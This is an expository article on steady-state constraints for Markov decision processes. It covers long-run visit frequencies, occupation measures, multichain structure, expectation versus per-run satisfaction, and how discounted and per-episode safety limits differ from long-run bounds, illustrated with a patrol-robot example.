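# Steady-state constraints: specifying how often an agent visits given sets of states in the long run

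## Agents, Markov chains and long-run frequencies

A steady-state constraint restricts how an agent divides its time over a run that never ends. In its simplest form, it bounds the share of time the agent spends in a given set of states in the long run. For example, the operator of a robot that patrols a building around the clock might require it to spend at least a fifth of its time at its charging dock.

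Such a requirement constrains a long-run average, unlike rules that forbid a place ("never enter the stairwell") or set a deadline. The robot may stay away from its dock for a whole day and still comply, as long as its share of time there, measured over longer and longer stretches, settles at 0.2 or more. For the same reason, a perfect first month doesn't show that the robot complies, because no finite stretch affects the long-run average. A rule about the order of events can't guarantee such a share either. A robot that docks after 10 steps, then after another 100, then after another 1,000, and so on, obeys the instruction "always eventually recharge", but its share of time at the dock falls to zero. *MULTIGAIN 2.0* (2023), which presents a software tool for computing policies from several kinds of requirement at once, accordingly treats steady-state constraints as a more quantitative companion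 to linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for requirements on order. In its example, an agent must spend at least 60% of the time in a set of green states.

Such bounds matter for systems that run indefinitely. *The steady-state control problem for Markov decision processes* (Akshay, Bertrand and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that must not spend too much time, on average, in a faulty state. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (Atia, Beckus and colleagues, 2020) mentions aircraft maintenance, where the long-run failure rate of components must stay below a small threshold, and communication networks, which must carry as much data as possible within limits on average delay.

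### An agent and its environment

Stating the requirement exactly needs a model of the robot's surroundings, and the standard one is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the agent is in a state s from a finite set S and takes one of the actions available there. The next state is s′ with probability T(s′ | s, action), which depends only on the current state and action. A reward R(s, action) measures how useful each step is, and an initial distribution gives the probability of starting in each state.

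The patrol robot needs only two states, P (on patrol) and D (at the dock), with two actions in each.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| P | continue | P with probability 0.9, D with probability 0.1 |
| P | return | D |
| D | leave | P |
| D | rest | D |

Each step in P earns a reward of 1, and each step in D earns 0. The 0.1 could represent the chance that a low-battery alarm ends the patrol early.

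A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is stationary if the choice depends only on the current state. A table of probabilities π(action | s) then describes it completely. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each state, while a randomized policy may spread it over several actions, as when the robot tosses a coin at the dock to decide whether to leave. The robot has four deterministic stationary policies, one for each pairing of continue or return with leave or rest, and infinitely many randomized ones.

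Fixing a stationary policy removes the element of choice and leaves a Markov chain, a process that jumps from state to state with set probabilities:

T_π(s′ | s) = Σ π(action | s) · T(s′ | s, action), summed over the actions available in s.

Two probabilities describe the robot's whole chain, the probability a of moving from P to D in one step and the probability b of moving from D to P. If the robot picks return with probability q whenever it is in P, then a = q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.9q, so a can take any value from 0.1 to 1. The number b is the probability of leave, and can take any value from 0 to 1.

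### Why the frequency is a limit of averages

Under return/leave, a robot that starts in P alternates forever between P and D, the dock. It spends half its time at the dock, including 5 of the first 10 steps and 50 of the first 101. However, the probability that it is at the dock is 0 at every odd step and 1 at every even step. This probability has no limit, so we cannot use a limiting probability to measure how much time the robot spends there.

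The long-run frequency of a state s is therefore a limit of averages,

f(s) = lim (1/n) · [Pr(S₁ = s) + Pr(S₂ = s) + … + Pr(Sₙ = s)] as n grows without end,

where Sₜ is the state at step t. The frequency of a set of states is the sum over its members. Mathematicians call this kind of limit a Cesàro limit. For a finite chain it always exists, as Atia and colleagues point out, even if the chain is periodic, meaning that returns to a state happen only at multiples of some whole number greater than one. (Return/leave has period 2.) Where the plain limit exists as well, the two agree, so nothing is lost by averaging.

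Akshay and colleagues instead defined the steady-state distribution as the plain limit. This definition fits their restriction to ergodic MDPs, in which every deterministic stationary policy yields an aperiodic chain where every state can be reached from every other. The patrol robot's MDP is not ergodic, because the return/leave policy yields a periodic chain and a robot that always rests never gets back from D to P.

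The averages are guaranteed to converge only under stationary policies. If the robot alternates between patrolling and resting, with each phase twice as long as the one before, the average share of time it spends at the dock keeps rising and falling and never converges.

With a stationary policy, a counting argument gives the dock frequency. The robot cannot enter the dock twice without leaving it in between, so over any stretch of time the number of moves from P to D and the number from D to P differ by at most one. Spread over an ever longer run, that difference vanishes. Write f for the dock frequency. Moves from P to D make up a share (1 − f)·a of all steps, and moves from D to P a share f·b, so

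(1 − f)·a = f·b, and hence f = a/(a + b).

*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) arrives at the same expression for another two-state chain. Whether the plain limit exists depends on 1 − a − b, the factor by which each step multiplies the gap between the current dock probability and a/(a + b). Under continue/leave the factor is −0.1, so the gap nearly disappears within a few steps. Under return/leave it is −1, so the gap changes sign at each step but does not shrink.

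| Deterministic policy | a | b | Dock frequency | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| continue / leave | 0.1 | 1 | 1/11 | 10/11 |
| return / leave | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| continue / rest | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| return / rest | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

None of the four gives a dock frequency of 0.2. Continue/leave falls below it and the other three exceed it. Even the best of those three patrols only half the time. Randomizing can give exactly 0.2, which requires a/(a + b) = 0.2, or b = 4a. This holds if the robot always continues in P (a = 0.1) and leaves the dock with probability 0.4 at each step. It also holds if the robot always leaves the dock (b = 1) and picks return with probability 1/6 while on patrol, which makes a = 0.25. Either way the robot patrols 80% of the time, the most that the requirement allows.

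The two randomized policies agree in how often they visit each state but differ in what the robot does there. The occupation measure captures both because it is the table of long-run frequencies of all state-action pairs. Under a stationary policy, each entry is f(s) · π(action | s).

| Randomized policy | P, continue | P, return | D, leave | D, rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always continue; leave with probability 0.4 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
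| return with probability 1/6; always leave | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0 |

The average reward per step is the sum of each entry of the occupation measure multiplied by the reward of its state-action pair. The average of any other quantity attached to states and actions can be computed the same way. Linear programs for computing policies use this fact, with the entries of the occupation measure as their unknowns.

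### Recurrent classes and kinds of MDP

A robot that always rests will eventually reach the dock and never return to P. P is then a transient state, meaning the agent may never return to it, and its long-run frequency is 0 however long the first patrol lasted. The set {D} is a recurrent class, a set of states that the agent never leaves once it enters and whose states it keeps revisiting. Under continue/leave and return/leave, P and D form a single recurrent class.

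The four deterministic policies thus each produce exactly one recurrent class, so the patrol robot is a unichain MDP. An MDP is multichain if some deterministic stationary policy produces two or more recurrent classes. Adding a single action, "hold", that keeps the robot in P with certainty would make this MDP multichain. Under the policy hold/rest, the robot stays forever in the state where it starts, so {P} and {D} are separate recurrent classes and the formula a/(a + b) becomes 0/0. The dock frequency is then 1 if the robot starts at the dock and 0 if it starts on patrol.

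Yu and colleagues attach the initial state to the occupation measure because long-run frequencies can depend on where the agent starts. *Steady-State Policy Synthesis for Verifiable Control* (Velasquez, 2019) could leave it out because its method searches only for policies under which every state can reach every other.

When there are several recurrent classes, the frequency in a single run can also differ from the expected frequency. If the robot with the hold/rest policy starts in P or D with equal probability, its expected dock frequency is 1/2, but the frequency in each run is either 0 or 1. An operator who asked for a fifth of the time at the dock would probably not be satisfied with this. Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies*, cite the standard result that if a stationary policy has a single recurrent class and the agent is certain to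 enter it, the frequency in almost every run equals the expected frequency. Jonáš, Kučera and colleagues (2025), in *Steady-State Strategy Synthesis for Swarms of Autonomous Agents*, define a policy as achieving a given list of frequencies only if almost every run has those frequencies.

Even with "hold" added, the robot can get from either state to the other by switching policies. The MDP is weakly communicating, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, apart from some states that are transient under every policy. If "leave" is also removed, the robot can still hold its position in P indefinitely, but once it docks it stays docked, so the MDP is no longer weakly communicating. Akshay and colleagues describe a two-state MDP with this structure.

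Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, explain the distinction by whether mistakes can be undone. In a weakly communicating MDP, a later policy can always undo a poor decision. In other MDPs, a robot may drive down a slope too steep to climb back up and be stuck with a worse long-run pattern. They consider essentially every real system with irrevocable decisions to be a multichain problem. If they are right, the unichain case, though convenient, is a poor guide to much of practice.

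Every unichain MDP is weakly communicating, but a multichain MDP may or may not be. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Rates of Value Iteration for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) classifies every MDP as multichain, including unichain ones. Velasquez uses "ergodic" and "unichain" as synonyms, though the patrol robot is unichain but not ergodic. It can also be hard to tell whether an MDP is unichain. John Tsitsiklis proved in 2007 that checking this condition is NP-hard, so no efficient general test is known for large models.

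### Origins

Operations researchers studied this problem before it had its current name, as part of work on constrained MDPs, in which an agent maximizes one expected reward, or minimizes one cost, subject to bounds on other expected quantities. Derman and Veinott (1972), in *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, minimized long-run average cost under linear constraints on state-action frequencies, without the earlier assumption that each deterministic policy has at most one recurrent class. Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, proved that in a unichain MDP with K such constraints the agent never needs to randomize in more than K states, so the patrol robot, which has one constraint, needs to randomize in at most one. Computer scientists interested in verification took up the question later. In 2013 Akshay and colleagues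 posed the steady-state control problem, which is to decide whether any policy attains an exact target distribution over the states of an ergodic MDP. They showed that stationary randomized policies suffice and that a linear program decides the problem in polynomial time, but that no algorithm can decide it in general if the agent observes its state only partially. Jonáš and colleagues credit Brázdil and others with a 2014 polynomial-time algorithm for general MDPs, whose policies may need infinite memory. In 2019 Velasquez introduced steady-state policy synthesis, which replaces the exact target with intervals, adds a reward to maximize and drops the assumption of ergodicity. Velasquez's example is a stranded robot that must spend at least 70% of its time at communication links and between 1% and 10% at a rendezvous point, in case a spaceship has come to collect it.

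## What a steady-state specification says

A steady-state specification is a list of pairs (L₁, [l₁, u₁]), (L₂, [l₂, u₂]) and so on, in which each Lᵢ is a set of states and each [lᵢ, uᵢ] is an interval between 0 and 1. In the definition that Atia and colleagues take over from Velasquez, a policy satisfies a pair if

lᵢ ≤ Σ f(s) ≤ uᵢ, summed over the states s in Lᵢ,

where f(s) is the long-run frequency of s under the policy. It satisfies the specification if it satisfies every pair on the list.

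The patrol robot's requirement is the single pair ({D}, [0.2, 1]). The test does not depend on reward, so a robot that rests forever also passes.

Listing states one by one is tedious in a large model. Velasquez, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications*, attach labels to states and write a pair as SS[l,u] ψ, where ψ is a Boolean formula over the labels. L is the set of states in which ψ holds, for example "on the ground floor and not charging". *MULTIGAIN 2.0* has a similar input language, in which a user types S<=0.1["stateLabel"] to cap the long-run share of all states with that label at a tenth.

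### Exact targets, overlapping sets and missing limits

The steady-state control problem of Akshay and colleagues is the strictest case, because its target fixes the frequency of every state. In the notation above, the target has a pair ({s}, [x, x]) for each state s. With only two states, this is no stricter than fixing the dock frequency, since the two frequencies sum to 1. In a building with 50 rooms, it fixes 49 independent numbers, and the agent can choose only how to produce them. Akshay and colleagues also study a version in which the target gives the share of each label. Every state has exactly one label, so the labelled sets never overlap.

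*LTL-Constrained Steady-State Policy Synthesis* (Křetínský, 2021) explicitly allows the sets to overlap, which affects which specifications are consistent. Minimum frequencies of 0.6 and 0.7 on two disjoint sets contradict each other, because they sum to 1.3 and the total cannot exceed 1. If the sets overlap, an agent can meet both minimums, but it must spend at least 0.3 of its time in states that belong to both sets.

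Křetínský's version also covers policies under which the average share of time never converges. The lowest level to which the running average keeps returning (its lower limit) must be at least l, and the highest such level (its upper limit) must be at most u. Suppose again that the patrol robot alternates between phases of patrol and rest that double in length, and that it follows continue/leave during the patrol phases. At the end of a long resting phase, rest has taken up about two thirds of all steps, and the average dock share is close to 2/3 + 1/3 · 1/11 = 23/33, or 0.70. At the end of a long patrol phase, it is close to 1/3 + 2/3 · 1/11 = 13/33, or 0.39. Atia and colleagues' definition doesn't apply here, because the frequency doesn't exist. Under Křetínský's definition, the robot satisfies the interval [0.2, 1] but not [0.4, 0.6].

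This extension is mostly for completeness. The policies that Křetínský's method computes always have proper limits, but the wider definition allows them to be compared with every possible policy, however irregular. Křetínský also defines a looser test, δ-satisfaction, which widens every interval by δ at both ends. With δ = 0.01, a dock frequency of 0.19 would pass.

With several agents, Jonáš and colleagues count a step towards a place if at least one agent is there. In their example, a team of technicians inspects devices, and two technicians who meet at one device do only one inspection. Under this definition, the frequencies of all places can sum to more than 1. If two patrol robots both follow return/leave, and one starts on patrol and the other at the dock, they cover both places at every step. If both start at the dock, they cover each place only half the time. Each robot's own frequencies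 are 1/2 and 1/2 in both cases, so a team's specification can't be checked from its members' separate frequencies alone.

### Floors, ceilings and conditional shares

An interval [l, 1] sets a minimum, and an interval [0, u] sets a maximum. A minimum for one set of states is also a maximum for all the other states combined. For example, if the agent is always either at the dock or on patrol, "at least 20% at the dock" and "at most 80% on patrol" are the same requirement.

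Bounds on actions work the same way, but they apply to entries of the occupation measure instead of state frequencies. Suppose "return" strains the motors, and the operator wants it used in at most 5% of all steps. If x(P, return) is the long-run frequency of taking "return" in P, the bound is x(P, return) ≤ 0.05. The policy that always continues, and leaves the dock with probability 0.4, never uses "return", so it satisfies the bound. The policy that returns with probability 1/6 uses it in 13% of steps and violates the bound. No bound on states alone could distinguish these two policies, since both spend 80% of their time in P.

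Some requirements concern a share of a share, such as "of the time in zone A, at most a tenth in B". As a ratio this reads f(A∩B) / f(A) ≤ 0.1, which is not linear in the frequencies. Multiplying by f(A) makes it linear:

f(A∩B) − 0.1 · f(A) ≤ 0.

Křetínský uses an inequality of this form to ensure that an agent visits certain states at least once every so many steps on average, whichever part of the environment it settles in. For the patrol robot, the rule "of the steps in P, at most a tenth use return" means that q, the probability of choosing "return" in P, is at most 0.1. Then a = 0.1 + 0.9q is at most 0.19. A dock frequency of exactly 0.2 requires b = 4a, so b is at most 0.76 and the robot must sometimes rest at the dock instead of leaving at once.

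The linear inequality also holds if the agent never enters A, because both terms are then 0. An operator who wants the agent to work in zone A and behave well there has to add a minimum for the long-run share of time the agent spends in A.

A list of linear bounds can't express an either-or requirement such as a robot spending either at least 80% of its time at the dock (as a standby unit) or at most 10% (as an active one). If such a list allows two sets of frequencies, it also allows every weighted average of them. Here it would have to allow frequencies of 0.8 and 0.1 but exclude their average, 0.45.

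Every bound in the format is a limit on a long-run average cost. For a ceiling u on f(L), the cost of a step is 1 if the agent is in L and 0 otherwise. The expected cost of step t is the probability of being in L at step t, and the long-run average of these probabilities is f(L) by definition. The average cost must therefore be at most u. For a floor l, the cost is −1 in L and 0 elsewhere, and its average must be at most −l. For the conditional share, the cost is 0.9 in states that belong to both A and B, −0.1 in the rest of A and 0 elsewhere, and its average must be at most 0.

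A steady-state specification is a constrained MDP whose costs are zeros and ones, averaged over an infinite run. Křetínský's method relies on this translation to use decades of results on long-run average rewards. Results on discounted costs, which weight early steps more heavily, don't carry over without further argument.

### On average over runs, or in each run

The long-run frequency is defined using probabilities, which average over everything that might happen, including the agent's own random choices. A specification in this form therefore bounds only the expected frequency. There may be no single run with that frequency, as with the hold/rest policy.

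*Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-Run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) defines both possible readings. For a reward function r and a single run, let A(r) be the long-run average of r along that run, or the lower limit of the running average if the running average doesn't converge. Both objectives use reward functions r₁, …, r_k and thresholds v₁, …, v_k.

| Reading | Requirement |
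|---|---|
| Expectation | E[A(rᵢ)] ≥ vᵢ for every i |
| Satisfaction | Pr[A(rᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every i] ≥ p |

If r is 1 in L and 0 elsewhere, A(r) is the share of the run that the agent spends in L. Under expectation, the average of this share over runs must respect the bounds, while under satisfaction, the share itself must respect them with probability at least p. Jonáš and colleagues use p = 1, which requires the share to respect the bounds in all runs except a set of probability 0.

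A file server example from Brázdil and colleagues illustrates the difference. A user has a 20% chance of a connection at 2,000 kB per second and an 80% chance of one at 20 kB per second. The expected speed of 416 kB per second is a sensible figure for the server's owner, because expectation suits someone who runs many copies of a system and looks at the total. Satisfaction suits someone who depends on one copy, such as a user who needs 1,500 kB per second and so cares only about the 20% chance of the faster connection.

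A specification can be satisfiable under expectation and impossible under satisfaction. Křetínský describes an MDP with two states, s and t. In s the agent can stay or move to t, and from t it can never return. The specification demands a frequency of exactly 0.5 for each state. The agent can meet it in expectation by tossing a fair coin once, at the start, to decide whether to stay in s forever or move to t. But no policy can produce a single run with those frequencies. If the agent never leaves s, the frequencies of s and t are 1 and 0, and if it leaves at any point, they are 0 and 1.

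The one-way door between s and t makes the divided runs unavoidable, but a policy can divide its runs without one. Before its first step, the patrol robot could choose at random either to rest at the dock forever, with probability 0.12, or to follow continue/leave forever, with probability 0.88. Its expected dock frequency is 0.12 · 1 + 0.88 · 1/11 = 0.2, as required, and its expected reward per step is 0.88 · 10/11 = 0.8, the same as for the best randomized stationary policies. Yet 12% of such robots do no work, and the other 88% spend less than the required fifth of their time at the dock. An operator with a single robot would rightly call this a failure, although the policy satisfies the specification as Atia and colleagues define it.

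When a bound applies to the expected frequency, a low ceiling still gives some protection in single runs, but a low floor gives very little. If the expected share of time in a faulty state is at most 1%, one run in a hundred could spend all its time there, but by Markov's inequality at most one run in ten spends 10% or more of its time there. If the expected share of time at a dock is at least 20%, up to 80% of runs could have a dock frequency of 0, as long as the remaining 20% never leave the dock.

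Published examples often use the expectation reading implicitly. In an example from Atia and colleagues, an agent on a large frozen island can move to either of two smaller islands but cannot return. The specification requires the agent to spend at least 25% of its time at the logs on one small island and at least 25% at the logs on the other. If the agent also cannot cross between the small islands, no single run can meet both minimums, and the specification makes sense only as an average over runs.

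*MULTIGAIN 2.0* includes a similar case. An agent on a three-by-three grid collects reward for visiting two burning cells, but it must fetch a watering can before entering either one and must spend at least 25% of its time in a home cell. The computed policy fetches the can and then switches at random into one of two disconnected cycles. Only one cycle includes the home cell, so runs that settle in the other never return to it. *MULTIGAIN 2.0* calls such results unintuitive. The tool has a "unichain" option that searches only for policies with a single recurrent class, so that one pattern of long-run behaviour occurs with probability 1.

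### Combining the two readings

An operator may want both kinds of guarantee. Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský (2015), in *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, treat them as one problem. Each reward can have one threshold for its expected long-run average and another that the average on a single run must reach with a stated probability. One of their examples, taken from an older textbook, limits how often an action is taken in the long run. A vendor decides each year whether to send a customer a catalogue, and wants the highest expected profit while almost surely keeping the long-run frequency of sending at or below a limit. In a softer version, the limit has to hold with probability 95%, so the best 5% of customers may receive catalogues very often.

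A specification with several bounds can be joint or conjunctive. A joint requirement sets one probability for all bounds to hold in the same run. A conjunctive requirement gives each bound its own probability, so different runs may break different bounds. If two bounds must each hold with probability 0.8, the probability that both hold in the same run is at least 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. It can be exactly 0.6, as in Chatterjee and colleagues' main example, where 60% of the runs meet both bounds, 20% meet only the first and 20% only the second. The joint and conjunctive versions are equivalent when every probability is 1.

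Their solution is a single linear program, and its treatment of almost-sure bounds explains how the readings are related. The program uses end components. An end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, in which the agent can remain forever and travel from any state to any other. Almost every run eventually stays inside one maximal end component, meaning one that is not part of a larger one. For a bound in expectation, the program adds up frequencies over the whole environment. For a bound that must hold in almost every run, it imposes the bound separately in each maximal end component C. A floor l on L becomes

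(time in states of L within C) ≥ l · (time in C),

which is a conditional share of the kind described above.

In Křetínský's two-state example, {s} and {t} are separate end components. An agent that settles in s spends all its time there instead of the required half, and one that settles in t spends none there. Both components violate the specification, so the program correctly has no solution. For probabilities below 1, Chatterjee and colleagues split each frequency into several, one for each subset of the bounds that a run might satisfy. The program then grows polynomially with the size of the MDP but, in the conjunctive version, exponentially with the number of bounds.

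Components can be treated separately because of a result that Chatterjee and colleagues call non-trivial. If a set of frequencies within an end component balances, meaning that the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it, then some policy produces exactly those frequencies in almost every run. Brázdil and colleagues had already concluded that, when the agent can get from any state to any other, any list of thresholds that some policy achieves in expectation can also be achieved in almost every run. Achieving the exact values may require unlimited memory, but stationary randomized policies can come as close as desired.

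This result guarantees that a suitable policy exists, but a particular policy may still be unsuitable, as the lot-drawing robot shows. The patrol robot can get from P to D and back, so the theorem applies to its MDP, and the randomized policies with a dock frequency of 0.2 meet the floor in almost every run. The lot-drawing policy has the same expected frequencies but misses the floor in most runs. For stationary policies in a unichain MDP, the two readings always agree, by the standard result that Altman and Shwartz cite. This is one reason why authors who assume a unichain MDP rarely say which reading they mean.

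### What frequencies leave out

An agent may visit states at the required frequencies in every run but in the wrong order. *Control Synthesis against LTL Specifications with Long-Run Visit Proportion Objectives* (Huang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a robot that moves between a transit area (T) and places to upload data (U), gather data (G) and recharge (R). Gathering involves long inspections, which the robot should preferably start with a full battery by going from R through T straight to G. The following comparison is between two paths, each an 11-step cycle that the robot repeats forever.

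| Path | One cycle | Share of steps in R–T–G sequences |
|---|---|---|
| First | T U T G U T G R T G R | 3/11 |
| Second | T G U T U T G R T G R | 6/11 |

Both paths spend 4/11 of their time in T, 2/11 in U, 3/11 in G and 2/11 in R. The first contains the desired sequence once per cycle, because the robot uploads next after its last recharge. The second contains it twice, because after its last recharge the robot goes through T to the gathering area at the start of the next cycle. Huang and colleagues measure how often a sequence occurs by counting its non-overlapping occurrences in one cycle, multiplying by the length of the sequence and dividing by the length of the cycle.

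Bounds on actions wouldn't help either. In each cycle, both paths contain three moves from T to G, two each from U to T, from G to R and from R to T, and one each from T to U and from G to U. Each action in this example leads to one certain next place, so the two occupation measures are identical. The paths differ in which moves follow one another. An ordinary steady-state bound can capture that difference if the model's states also record the last two places the robot visited, which makes the model larger. "At G, having come from R through T" is then a set of states, with frequency 1/11 on the first path and 2/11 on the second.

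Frequencies also don't specify when visits happen. A robot that docks every fifth step and one that alternates between a week of patrolling and 42 hours of docking both have a dock frequency of 0.2. *Optimizing Local Satisfaction of Long-Run Average Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) addresses this by using frequencies over a fixed number of consecutive steps.

The limit matters most when a bound is 0. The pair (L, [0, 0]) permits any finite number of visits to L, and even infinitely many if they grow ever rarer, like the dockings after 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, so it does not forbid visiting L. Křetínský gives a second two-state example, in which the agent can move from s to t and must then return immediately. It must spend 100% of its time in s in the long run and also visit t infinitely often. It does both if it moves to t with probability 1/n at step n. On average, it then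 makes about 14 visits in the first million steps and only about 7 more in the rest of the first billion.

Such behaviour can also arise when nobody has asked for it. Jonáš and colleagues describe three states in a row with target long-run frequencies of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The agent must cross the middle state to get from one end to the other, so a stationary policy can only come close to the target, with frequencies of 0.5 − δ, 2δ and 0.5 − δ for any small δ. To hit the target exactly in almost every run, the agent must stay at each end for longer and longer before it crosses again. If the middle state were a corridor full of people, a robot that behaved this way would satisfy an upper limit of 0 on its long-run frequency there, but it would keep crossing the corridor forever.

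An operator who wants the agent never to visit certain states has to remove every action that could lead to them. States that the agent only passes through before it settles have a long-run frequency of 0 whatever the agent does there, so Atia and colleagues add a separate bound on the expected number of visits to them.

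## How steady-state bounds differ from discounted and per-episode limits

In safe reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by trial and error while keeping within limits, researchers usually bound an expected total cost rather than set a steady-state bound. The total either gives later steps less and less weight or covers a single episode, a stretch of activity after which the agent starts afresh. A policy can satisfy a limit of this kind and badly violate a steady-state bound, or the reverse, even when the two look much alike.

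### Three ways to count visits

Let L be a set of states, and let pₜ be the probability that the agent is in L at step t, counting from 0. Three common quantities combine these probabilities differently.

| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Long-run frequency | limit of (p₀ + p₁ + … + pₙ₋₁)/n as n grows without end |
| Discounted visit share | (1 − γ) · (p₀ + γp₁ + γ²p₂ + …) |
| Expected visits per episode | p₀ + p₁ + p₂ + …, up to the end of the episode |

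If episodes vary in length, pₜ in the last row is the probability that, at step t, the episode is still running and the agent is in L.

The weights (1 − γ)γᵗ add up to 1, so the discounted visit share lies between 0 and 1, like a frequency. But most of the weight falls on the beginning of the run. At γ = 0.99, the first 69 steps account for half the weight, whereas no finite number of steps affects the long-run frequency.

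The discounted visit share is also the exact long-run frequency of a different agent. Suppose that after each step, with probability 1 − γ, someone carries the robot back to where it started. De Cooman and Suykens (2024), in *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints*, give a recursive formula for the discounted share d(s) of a state s:

d(s) = (1 − γ) · (probability of starting in s) + γ · Σ d(s′) · T_π(s | s′), summed over all states s′.

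The same equation holds for the long-run frequencies of the robot that someone keeps carrying back. The robot arrives in s by a restart or an ordinary move, and the two terms on the right are the shares of steps at which each happens. A discounted limit at γ = 0.99 is therefore a steady-state bound for an agent that restarts every 100 steps on average. For an agent that never restarts, the discounted share and the long-run frequency can differ greatly.

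Similar notation makes steady-state and discounted bounds easy to confuse. De Cooman and Suykens place lower and upper bounds on d(s), which look like a steady-state specification, and call 1 − γ times the discounted total the "average reward". Units also cause errors, because many papers bound the total and leave out the factor 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, a share of 0.1 corresponds to a total of 10. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define the visit share with the factor but then equate the total cost with a plain sum over shares. Moving a threshold from one formula to the other would make it wrong by a factor of 100 at this γ.

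### Limits on steps, episodes and whole runs

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven kinds of limit, all for episodes of fixed length. Two of them bound an expected discounted total of costs or visits to unsafe states. A third bounds the probability that an episode includes any unsafe visit, and a fourth bounds the expected cost of each step. The other three must hold with probability 1. One of these limits the discounted total, and two limit the cost of every step, one with a fixed threshold and the other with a threshold that varies over time. None of the seven limits a long-run frequency, although Wachi and colleagues say their key ideas extend to endless and undiscounted problems.

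The more recent survey by Kushwaha and colleagues adds requirements written in temporal logic and limits on tail risk, such as the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. It too uses expected total cost by default, but *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a category for "mean-valued" constraints, which bound an average cost instead of a discounted sum.

The table below compares the main kinds of limit for a set L that the agent should mostly avoid.

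| Limit | Condition | Permits | Forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run frequency | f(L) ≤ u | any finite number of visits | an expected long-run share of time in L above u |
| Discounted visit share | d(L) ≤ u | staying in L forever, from a late enough step | long stays in L near the start |
| Expected visits per episode | at most k | a large share of time in L, if episodes are short | more than k visits per episode on average |
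| Probability of any visit in an episode | at most δ | long stays in L in a few episodes | even brief visits in more than a share δ of episodes |
| Probability at each step | pₜ ≤ u for every t | a few runs that never leave L | a single step at which pₜ exceeds u |
| Every step, with probability 1 | pₜ = 0 for every t | no visits | any visit |

A ceiling u on pₜ at every step implies the same ceiling on the long-run frequency and the discounted share, since both are averages of the pₜ. The converse is false. Under return/leave, the patrol robot has a dock frequency of 0.5, but it is certain to be at the dock on every second step.

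A limit on the expected number of steps in L also limits the probability of entering L at all. If the expected number is at most 0.01 per episode, at most 1% of episodes can include a visit, as Wachi and colleagues show with Boole's inequality. However, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the two formulations are not equivalent. If 1% of episodes include a visit and the agent spends 1,000 steps in L in each of them, the expected number of steps in L is 10 per episode.

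A discounted limit does not make an endless run safe, even if it must hold with probability 1. Wachi and colleagues describe a way to enforce such a limit step by step. The agent starts with a budget equal to the permitted total, and after each step it subtracts the cost of that step and divides the remainder by γ. The discounted total stays within the limit exactly when no step costs more than the remaining budget. If γ = 0.99 and the permitted share is 0.1, the initial budget is 10, and it grows by about 1% with every step outside L. After 230 such steps it exceeds 100, which is the discounted cost of staying in L forever. An agent that stays out of L for 230 steps, then enters and remains there, therefore respects the limit in every run, even though its long-run frequency in L is 1.

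### A trap and an early burst

The agent in that example was exploiting the discount, but a policy can fall through the same gap by accident. Suppose a robot patrols a floor with an open stairwell. At each step it falls in with probability 0.001, and it can never get out. The probability that it has fallen by step t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ, which tends to 1, so the long-run frequency of the stairwell is 1. The discounted visit share is

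0.001γ / (1 − 0.999γ), which at γ = 0.99 is 0.00099/0.01099, or about 0.09.

A discounted limit of 0.1 therefore accepts a policy that is certain to end at the bottom of the stairs. An agent that restarts every 100 steps on average usually restarts before it falls, because a fall takes 1,000 steps on average. With a higher discount factor, the limit rejects this policy, because the share rises to 0.50 at γ = 0.999 and to 0.91 at γ = 0.9999. But for any γ below 1, the limit would still accept a policy that takes long enough to fall.

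Discounting affects limits on the probability of failure in the same way. Kushwaha and colleagues note that if entering a failure state counts as 1, the discounted total is "essentially" the discounted probability of failure. For the stairwell, this discounted probability is 0.091 at γ = 0.99, although the actual probability of an eventual fall is 1.

Discounting can even favour a policy that leads into the trap. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step on the floor with the stairwell and nothing once it has fallen, but can instead earn 0.5 per step in a safe, closed corridor. At γ = 0.99, the discounted average reward is 0.91 for the dangerous floor and 0.5 for the corridor, and the dangerous floor also passes the safety limit. In the long run, however, the average reward is 0 for the floor and 0.5 for the corridor. *ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2024), which presents a learning algorithm for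 long-run average constraints, warns that discounted safety costs steer the search towards policies that are safe only in the short term. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) likewise warns that a bound on discounted cost need not enforce the same bound on the long-run average.

The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose technicians keep a new robot at its dock for 10,000 steps of testing, and it never docks again. Its long-run dock frequency is 0, but with γ = 0.99 its discounted dock share is 1 − γ^10,000, which is within 10⁻⁴³ of 1. If the operator wanted the robot to keep away from the dock, a discounted ceiling would reject this policy because of a test phase that has no effect on long-run behavior. If the operator wanted the robot at the dock at least 20% of the time, a discounted floor would accept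 it even though it never recharges after its tests. Spending only the first 23 steps at the dock would be enough to meet that floor, since it gives a discounted share of 0.206.

### Ending episodes sooner

When an agent really does restart, per-episode counts and long-run frequencies are linked by the renewal formula:

long-run frequency = (expected visits per episode) / (expected episode length).

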